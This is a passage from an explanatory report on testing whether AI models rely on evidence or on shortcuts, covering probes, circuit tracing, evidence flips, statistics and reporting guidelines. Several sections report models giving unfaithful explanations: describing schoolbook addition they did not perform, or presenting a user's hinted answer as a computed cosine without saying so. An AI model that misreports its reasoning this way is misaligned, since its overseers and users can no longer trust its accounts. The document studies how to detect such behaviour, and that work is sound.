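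Researchers also compared the model's internal steps with its explanations. Asked for 36 + 59, the model answered 95. One set of features estimated that the sum was near 92, while another worked out that it ended in 5, because 6 + 9 does. When asked how it got the answer, the model said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, as taught in school. This explanation was unfaithful, but the model had still used the evidence, because its answer came from the two numbers.

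In one test, a model was given the case of a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had severe pain in her upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. When asked which other symptom to check for, the model chose visual disturbances, a warning sign of pre-eclampsia. Features for pre-eclampsia were active in the model although the prompt never named the condition. The pregnancy contributed most to activating them, followed by the blood pressure. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits a gallbladder or bile duct problem. This is good evidence that the model reached its original answer through the diagnosis. But this was a textbook case, and in a less clear one the researchers could not tell whether the model had compared the possible diagnoses.

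The team also traced a shortcut. The model had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and the user said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model could not calculate the cosine directly, and the features showed it dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8, which it then presented as the cosine. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved the model away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, the model's working consistently led to the new one. This test needs no access to the model's internals and would have revealed the dependence on the hint by itself, but the diagram also shows how the model used the hint.

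Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are selected successes. The replacement model reproduces the original imperfectly. The method also does not trace why the model attends to one part of the prompt over another, so it cannot explain why the model attended to the user's hint. The researchers had a clear idea of what they might find, which an evaluator looking for an unknown shortcut would lack.

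Failing to find an intermediate step is harder to interpret than finding one. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes evidence that models skip the intermediate step on questions prone to shortcuts. If an evaluator finds no Texas features, the model may have gone directly to the answer, or the method may have failed to detect them.

### Information that is present but not used

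A less demanding method is to train a *probe*, a small program that predicts something from a model's activations. For example, researchers could record a model's activations on thousands of X-rays and train a probe to predict whether each image has a scanner mark. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about the mark, but the model may not use it to make a diagnosis.

In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave three small open models multiple-choice questions with hints that pointed to one of the options, and trained probes to predict which option the hint had favoured. For two of the models, the probes were right more than 86% of the time at the end of the reasoning, even though the researchers had excluded traces that mentioned the hint. The probes also did well when the model's answer had not followed the hint, so detecting the hint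 with a probe does not show that the hint determined the answer.

A model can also have the required evidence without using it. *MedProb* (Nourbakhsh, Yang and Rios, 2026) trained probes to pick the right answer to questions about medical images from a model's activations. On three benchmarks, Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 68% when it answered normally, while the probe averaged 82% from its activations. The probe had an advantage because it learned from up to 1,000 questions with known answers, but the model evidently had useful information that it did not use in its answers. An evaluator who took the probe's success as evidence that the model relied on that information would be wrong in many of these cases.

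Researchers have to intervene to show that a model uses a piece of information. *Confidence Without Cause* (Mishra, Sharma and Kumar, 2026) did this with physics problems that contained an irrelevant detail. One problem gave an object's mass and speed, asked for its kinetic energy, and also mentioned the area of the laboratory floor. A program proved for each problem that the detail could not affect the correct answer. Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly whatever the floor area was, but when the area rose from 10 to 80 m², the probability it assigned to the correct answer fell by almost two-thirds. Changing the irrelevant detail reduced this probability by at least 39% in half of the 140 problems.

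The team then took 20 problems on which the effect was strong and switched off four attention heads (components that move information between words) in one layer of the model. This removed an average of 97% of the drop, counting any overshoot as full removal. Random changes of the same size removed about 2%. Accuracy on 40 other problems hardly changed, so the intervention had not simply damaged the model. The heads therefore helped carry the detail's influence. But the same approach had no reliable effect in two other models, so researchers may have to search each model separately.

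### How accurately probes detect shortcuts

A probe can also predict directly whether an answer depends on a shortcut. To train one, researchers need example answers that they already know do or do not depend on a shortcut, and they usually get these from behavioural tests. Mirtaheri and Belkin used a hint test, and labelled an answer as driven by the hint if the model chose the hinted option only when it had the hint.

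They measured the probes by AUC, as Zech and colleagues did with their pneumonia models. Before the model wrote any reasoning, the probes' AUC was between 0.65 and 0.82 (guessing gives 0.5). After the model finished reasoning, the probes did better than GPT-5-nano, a small model that read the whole trace and judged whether the hint had led to the answer.

A probe could score well on that comparison by detecting whether the answer is correct, not whether the model relied on the hint. The comparison covers only answers that match the hint, and a model that is usually right will choose the hinted option on its own mainly when that option is correct. Hint-driven answers will more often be wrong. A probe that detects correctness might miss the cases in which a model is right only because of the hint. Mirtaheri and Belkin note that models may process correct and misleading hints differently.

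Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) tested those cases in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*. They took mathematics problems that a model had answered wrongly, added a hint pointing to the right answer, and kept the traces in which the model switched to that answer without mentioning the hint. They compared these with traces from problems the model had solved unaided, so every answer in the comparison was correct. They also tested probes on traces that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful.

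| What the detector had to find | Model | AUC of the probe | AUC of the best alternative tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers obtained with an unmentioned hint | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.75 | 0.65 (a probe given only the question) |
| Correct answers obtained with an unmentioned hint | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.84 | 0.75 (a classifier that read the text) |
| Unfaithful reasoning behind correct answers, labelled by people | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.70 | 0.83 (a judge model) |
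| Unfaithful reasoning behind wrong answers, labelled by people | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.67 | 0.68 (a judge model) |
| Confidence affected by an irrelevant detail in physics | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.76 | 0.73 (the model's uncertainty about its next word) |

The last row comes from Mishra and colleagues, who found no statistically significant difference between the two figures. The judge's figures cover traces from the model named in the row and three others.

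The probes do better than chance, but often only slightly better than simpler methods. In the first row, a probe given only the question reached 0.65, probably because the problems a model fails are harder than those it solves. The labels are also uncertain. When given another attempt without the hint, the models solved 59% of the problems they had first got wrong, so some answers labelled as hint-driven may not have needed the hint.

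Human labellers may miss a shortcut that leaves no sign in the trace, so their labels favour judge models, which read the same text. Angdembay and colleagues found that the documentation for their human-labelled dataset had swapped the codes for correct and incorrect answers, so anyone who relied on it would have misread the labels.

Probes may also fail on new kinds of cases. Angdembay and colleagues told seven models to justify an answer they had been given, and probes could distinguish these traces from genuine solutions in every model. But the team found no reliable sign that such probes worked on the human-labelled traces. Probes trained on unfaithful reasoning behind wrong answers also did not work reliably on unfaithful reasoning behind correct answers, or vice versa.

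### Rare shortcuts and closed models

Even a fairly good detector can produce mostly false alarms if the shortcut is rare. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) changed facts in passages that models were supposed to use and cite. Depending on the model, 1.2% to 15.7% of the classifiable claims kept the original fact, which suggests that the model had answered from memory. The best detectors compared the probabilities the model gave to the disputed words with and without the passages, and averaged an AUC of about 0.79.

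A detector of about that quality might catch 60% of the claims that came from memory and wrongly flag 20% of the others. If 8% of claims came from memory, about four in five of its flags would be false. Abbas and colleagues conclude that the signal is too inaccurate to act on, and add that it measures what the model had already learned rather than what it used.

Probes and activation patching also require a model's activations, which an outside evaluator can get for an open model but usually not for a commercial one. Lindsey and colleagues could trace Claude 3.5 Haiku because they worked at the company that built it. Most of the probe results come from open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence of how well probes would detect shortcuts in the leading models of 2026.

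## Combining the tests and reporting the result

Most evaluators can't see inside the model they are testing, so they have to rely on its answers. Each behavioural test addresses a different claim, so the evaluator should write down the claim before choosing the tests. Someone judging another team's claim can start from the tests that team ran and work out which claims they could support.

### Which test bears on which claim

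| Claim | Test | Result that supports the claim | What the test leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The benchmark needs the evidence. | Remove the evidence. | Accuracy falls to the best score possible without it. | Whether a stronger model could manage without it, and which part of the evidence matters |
| The model responds to the evidence. | Flip the evidence, with null edits as a baseline. | Answers follow the flips and stay the same after null edits. | Whether a shortcut moved along with the evidence, and why the model kept any old answers |
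| A named cue does not move the model. | Change the cue, with an equally large edit elsewhere as a control. | Answers change no more often than after the control edit. | All the cues that nobody changed |
| The reasoning is sound. | Have someone grade it without knowing whether the answer is right. | The reasoning establishes the answer by an acceptable route. | Whether that reasoning produced the answer |
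| The stated reasons are the real ones. | Plant a hint, or edit the passage the model cites. | The model mentions the hint, or its answer changes with the passage. | Whether it would disclose other influences |

The first claim is about a benchmark, and the others are about a model. A team that reports only that accuracy drops sharply when the images are removed has supported the first claim, at least for the models it tested, but none of the others.

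### Starting with the cheapest test

A sensible order of work is:

1. Write the specification for each item, and read the dataset's history and any logs of what the model opened.
2. Run the unedited items at least twice.
3. Run them again without the evidence.
4. Make the edits that a script can do, such as shuffling options or covering a scanner mark.
5. Build withdrawals and flips, and check what each one supports.
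6. Pay experts to grade the reasoning.
7. Examine the model's activations, if they are available.

Human labor usually costs more than running the model. Deswal estimated that Gemini's 320 responses in the test with conflicting documents cost $0.56, but two people had to read all 160 versions of the documents. Zhang and Li built and checked every edited dataset by hand, which is partly why they covered only 22 problems.

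Early results can make later tests unnecessary. If a model is nearly as accurate without the evidence as with it, a high score on that benchmark does little to show that a model used the evidence, and expert grading won't fix this problem. Researchers who want to make a claim about the model itself still need to change the evidence so that the correct answer changes, and check whether the model's answer changes to match.

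The evaluator should flip a random sample of all questions, including those the model can answer without the evidence. After standard distillation, the small model that Xu and colleagues trained kept its old answer on 49% of flips in the quarter of questions where its initial preference was strongest, and on 17% in the quarter where it was weakest. An evaluator who flipped only questions with a weak initial preference would have thought the model much more responsive to the evidence than it was.

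### Controls on the edited materials

An edited file should differ from the original only in the evidence. While Zhang and Li were developing their tests, one agent found a revealing file name left in the header of a compressed file and discovered that they had swapped some data. Their files also came with ready-made summaries of gene activity, which would still have shown the original evidence after an edit.

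They solved both problems by passing every version through one program, which removed the summaries and wrote all the files in the same format. The original must go through the program too, or its format would set it apart. For X-rays, an evaluator can save every version with the same software, file name and compression, and remove the metadata about the scanner and patient.

The evaluator also has to check each edit. For data files, this means recalculating a statistic chosen in advance, but edits to text need more checks. When Xu and colleagues edited research papers, they replaced the decisive fact with one of the same kind (a gain of 4.2 points might become 2.4). Software checked that nothing still supported the old answer, and a reviewer then read each test pair without seeing any model's output. Once testing had begun, their rule was to reject ambiguous pairs rather than repair them,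 because an evaluator who has seen the results could influence them by choosing which pairs to repair.

Null edits should resemble the real edits as closely as possible. As one control, Xu and colleagues inserted irrelevant paragraphs from another paper, matched for length, section type and broad topic. If accuracy had fallen as much after these insertions as after the flips, the flips could have lowered accuracy by disrupting the text rather than by changing the evidence.

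Answers to unedited items may vary little between repeat runs if the questions are multiple-choice. On the four synthetic genetics problems, which asked for numbers, two runs of Claude Sonnet 5 on identical data agreed only 25% of the time, so a changed answer after an edit would have been weak evidence that the edit had an effect. Companies also update their models. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* (2026) advises researchers to record the version name and the exact dates of use. Running the original and edited versions in mixed order over the same days also helps, because the effect of an update between them could be mistaken for an effect of the edit.

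### Refusals, conflicts and errors

Suppose two models each follow 70 of 100 flips. The first gives wrong answers on the other 30, while the second gives 10 wrong answers and declines to answer 20. A single score of 70% doesn't show this difference, which matters in a hospital because a refusal sends the case to a doctor and a wrong answer may not.

For each version, the evaluator should separately count correct answers, wrong answers, refusals, reports of a conflict, and unusable responses, such as those blocked by a content filter. Gu and colleagues left out questions that triggered such filters, and a reader needs to know how many they left out to judge whether the remaining questions are typical.

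### How many items the claim needs

For a rate *p* measured on *n* independent items, the 95% interval extends roughly this far on either side:

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

The Claude agents' evidence-grounded accuracy was 41% on 18 questions. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.41 × 0.59 / 18), or about 23 points, so the true rate could be anywhere from 18% to 64%. The table shows how the margin shrinks with more questions.

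| Items | Margin around a rate of 41% |
|---|---|
| 18 | 23 points |
| 50 | 14 points |
| 100 | 10 points |
| 200 | 7 points |
| 400 | 5 points |

Halving the margin takes four times as many items.

Extra runs on the same questions are no substitute for more questions. If an agent nearly always gives the same answer to a question, its second and third runs add almost no information about how it would do on other questions. Three Claude models ran three times on each of the 18 questions, and putting all 162 runs into the formula would give a misleadingly small margin of 8 points. The margin is 23 points when all the runs on a question agree, and somewhat smaller when they don't. Zhang and Li calculated their intervals by question. GPT-5.6 Sol followed 65% of flips, with an interval from 44% to 85%, or about 20 points either way.

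Readers can sometimes work out the number of runs from the published figures. When Gu and colleagues swapped the images in 40 medical questions, every reported percentage was a multiple of 1/120, which suggests three runs per question. GPT-5's score of 51.7% on the swapped images has a margin of error of 9 points if the sample size is taken as 120 runs, or 15 points if it is taken as 40 questions. Its drop from 83.3% is too large to be chance either way. The gap between o3 (52.5%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (47.5%) is equivalent to two of the 40 questions.

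A perfect score on a small test still leaves uncertainty about a model's accuracy. Zhang and Li report Sonnet 5's accuracy on the original data as 100%, with an interval from 100% to 100%. Their method resamples the observed results, which contained no errors, so every resample also scores 100%. An exact calculation for 18 correct answers out of 18 gives an interval from about 81% to 100%.

### Analysing pairs

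When an evaluator tests a model on the original and edited versions of each item, comparing the results item by item is more precise than comparing the two totals. Suppose that covering a scanner mark lowers a model's accuracy on 400 X-rays from 80% to 75%. If we treat the two scores as coming from different X-rays, the 95% interval for the drop is −1 to 11 points, so the drop could be due to chance. But if the model lost 28 correct answers and gained 8, comparing the results for each X-ray narrows the interval to 2 to 8 points. The model's results on the other 364 X-rays didn't change, so differences in their difficulty no longer add noise.

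McNemar's exact test uses only the items whose outcomes differ between two conditions. Deswal applied it to the instruction that told models to classify the evidence before answering. For Qwen, 16 of the 40 questions had different outcomes under the two prompts, and Qwen did better with the plain prompt on 15 of them. If the instruction made no difference, a split at least that lopsided would occur about once in 2,000 tries. For Gemini, only one question had a different outcome, so the comparison was inconclusive.

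Items may also share a source. Xu and colleagues drew their main set of 5,049 questions from 1,585 papers, and a model that misunderstands one paper may miss several questions about it. They used a paired bootstrap grouped by paper, which works like this:

1. Draw papers at random from the test set, allowing repeats, until there are as many as in the original set.
2. For each paper drawn, take all its questions, with the results on both the original and the edited version.
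3. Calculate the difference of interest.
4. Repeat 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences is the interval.

Distillation raised accuracy by 3.4 points on the original papers and lowered it by 5.3 points on the flipped ones, a difference of 8.7 points (bootstrap interval 5.1 to 12.4). Because the interval excludes zero, the study can support the claim that distillation affected the two kinds of paper differently, although the size of the difference remains uncertain.

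### A worked example with 200 X-rays

The numbers in this example are invented. An evaluator has 200 chest X-ray questions built like the one specified earlier, each about a different patient at hospital A. Each of the five options is correct for 40 patients, and the model may also reply that the materials are insufficient.

For the flips, the evaluator pairs patients who have different diagnoses but similar ages and the same scanner, then swaps their X-rays. The panel of radiologists has already read every X-ray without the history, so the evaluator knows which answer each one supports. Each X-ray appears once as an original and once as a replacement, so the replacements can't be harder to read overall than the originals.

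| Test | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with the X-ray | 164 of 200 (82%) | 77% to 87% |
| Same answer on a repeat run | 192 of 200 (96%) | 93% to 99% |
| Same answer with a slightly brighter X-ray | 190 of 200 (95%) | 92% to 98% |
| Correct without the X-ray | 58 of 200 (29%) | 23% to 35% |
| Followed the flip, all questions | 140 of 200 (70%) | 64% to 76% |
| Followed the flip, where the original answer was correct | 124 of 164 (76%) | 69% to 82% |
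| Sound explanation for a correct answer | 123 of 164 (75%) | 68% to 82% |

The intervals use the simple formula. A bootstrap that kept each pair of patients together would be better, because they share two X-rays.

Brightening the X-rays changed 10 answers and rerunning the test with the original X-rays changed 8, so brightness made little difference. Without the X-ray, the model declined 30 questions and answered 170. It got 58 of those right, compared with about 34 expected from guessing, so the text contains some clues to the answers. One may be the patient's age, since heart failure is more common in older people. Of the 164 questions the model answered correctly with the X-ray, it got 112 wrong or declined them without it.

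The model answered correctly for 82% of the 200 X-rays when each was paired with its own question, and for 70% of the same X-rays when each was paired with another patient's question. A paired analysis gives an interval of 5 to 19 points for this 12-point gap. The images were identical, so something in the text probably led the model to some wrong answers. Of the 40 correct answers that did not follow the flip, 24 stayed the same and 16 changed to a third option or a refusal. Evidence-grounded accuracy, which also requires the answer to change when the X-ray is missing, was 48% (96 of 200). It excludes 28 answers that followed a flip but stayed the same without any X-ray.

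Two radiologists graded the explanations and found them sound for 123 of the 164 correct answers. The model also followed the flip in 104 of those cases, but not in the other 19.

These results justify a sentence such as:

*On 200 chest X-ray questions from hospital A, the model chose the correct diagnosis for 82% (95% interval 77% to 87%), and on 76% of those questions (69% to 82%) it switched to the newly supported diagnosis when given another patient's X-ray.*

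These results do not justify the claim that the model recognizes pneumonia from the white patch in the lung. The evaluator exchanged whole images, so any other cue, such as a chest drain, moved with the image. Ruling out those cues would take separate tests. The results also do not show how well the model would perform at hospital B.

### Common faulty inferences

| Inference | Correction |
|---|---|
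| The model is right without the image, so it ignores the image. | It may be able to use either the image or the text. Flip the image. |
| The model fails without the image, so it uses the right part of it. | Removing the image also removes any shortcut inside it. Change the finding and the suspected cue separately. |
| The answer changed after the edit, so the model used the evidence. | Answers also vary between runs. Compare with repeat runs and null edits, and check that the new answer is the one the edit supports. |
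| The model did not follow the flip, so it was remembering the answer. | It may have misread the new evidence or distrusted it. Count how often it kept the old answer and how often it reported a conflict. |
| The model ignored the scanner mark, so it uses no shortcuts. | The test covers only that mark. |
| The explanation is sound, so the answer depended on it. | The model may have written it afterwards. Change the evidence it mentions. |
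| 76% of correct answers followed the flip and 75% had sound explanations, so 57% did both. | Multiplying assumes that the two are unrelated. In the invented example, the count was 104 of 164, or 63%. |
| One model followed 72% of flips and another 59%, so the first relies more on evidence. | Those are Haiku's and Opus 5.5's figures on 18 questions. Calculate an interval for the difference, item by item. |

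### What benchmarks and reporting guidelines ask for

Some benchmarks for scientific agents already include a partial check. Zhang and Li describe one that compares scores with and without the data, one that compares scores on real and shuffled data, and one that swaps labels in a single test. They recommend that benchmarks supply a checked withdrawal and flip for each item, offer an option to answer that the data are insufficient, and report accuracy without data and evidence-grounded accuracy alongside ordinary accuracy.

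Medical reporting guidelines cover much of the information a reader would need, but the main one for language models doesn't include these tests. *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) has 19 main items and 50 subitems, under which authors should report their metrics, prompts, model version and settings, and how well human assessors agreed. They should also give the dates of the oldest and newest text used in development and in evaluation, which helps a reader judge whether the model could have seen the test questions in training. One item covers how users should handle poor or missing input, but no item requires authors to remove or alter the evidence and report what happens. A study could therefore comply fully and still describe a model that never used the images.

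Other guidance focuses mainly on wrong answers. *Best Practices and Checklist for Reviewing Artificial Intelligence-Based Medical Imaging Papers* (2025) calls for an analysis of incorrectly classified cases. That analysis would miss cases the model got right because of a scanner mark, so reviewers should also ask for an analysis of a sample of correct cases. The checklist also calls for explanations, which are often heat maps. *Advances in artificial intelligence for brain imaging and computer-aided diagnosis* (2026), a review of the field, warns that a plausible map is not enough and recommends deletion experiments and counterfactual analysis, which are similar to the removals and flips described here.

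STARD-AI is the relevant reporting guideline for studies that measure how accurately an AI system diagnoses disease. Sounderajah, Guni and Liu (2025) present it as a minimum set of criteria in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*. According to *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology* (2026), it emphasizes where the data came from, how people labelled them, how the images were processed and how the system performed on outside data. Those details can help a reader spot a possible shortcut, such as when positive and negative X-rays come from different hospitals. Readers comparing two systems can use QUADAS-C, a tool for judging bias in such comparisons. *Appraising Artificial Intelligence Studies in Dental and Maxillofacial Imaging* (2026) explains that the tool's users check whether both systems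 were given the same or randomly assigned cases, and whether the people interpreting one system's result knew the other's.

Many studies leave out basic details of how they tested the model. In *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies*, Suh, Jeong and colleagues (2026) reviewed 246 radiology studies published between late 2022 and the end of 2024. Only 56 (22.8%) stated how many times they put each question to the model. Of the 51 that repeated their questions, 28 analysed how consistent the answers were. Only 68 of the 246 studies gave the exact model version, and 101 gave the full prompts.

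The share of studies with full prompts was 51.6% before TRIPOD-LLM first appeared online in July 2024 and 30.3% after. This is weak evidence about the guideline's effect, because authors whose papers came out in the following five months had probably finished their work without it. When a study doesn't report repeat runs, readers can't tell how many of the answers that changed after an edit would have changed without it.
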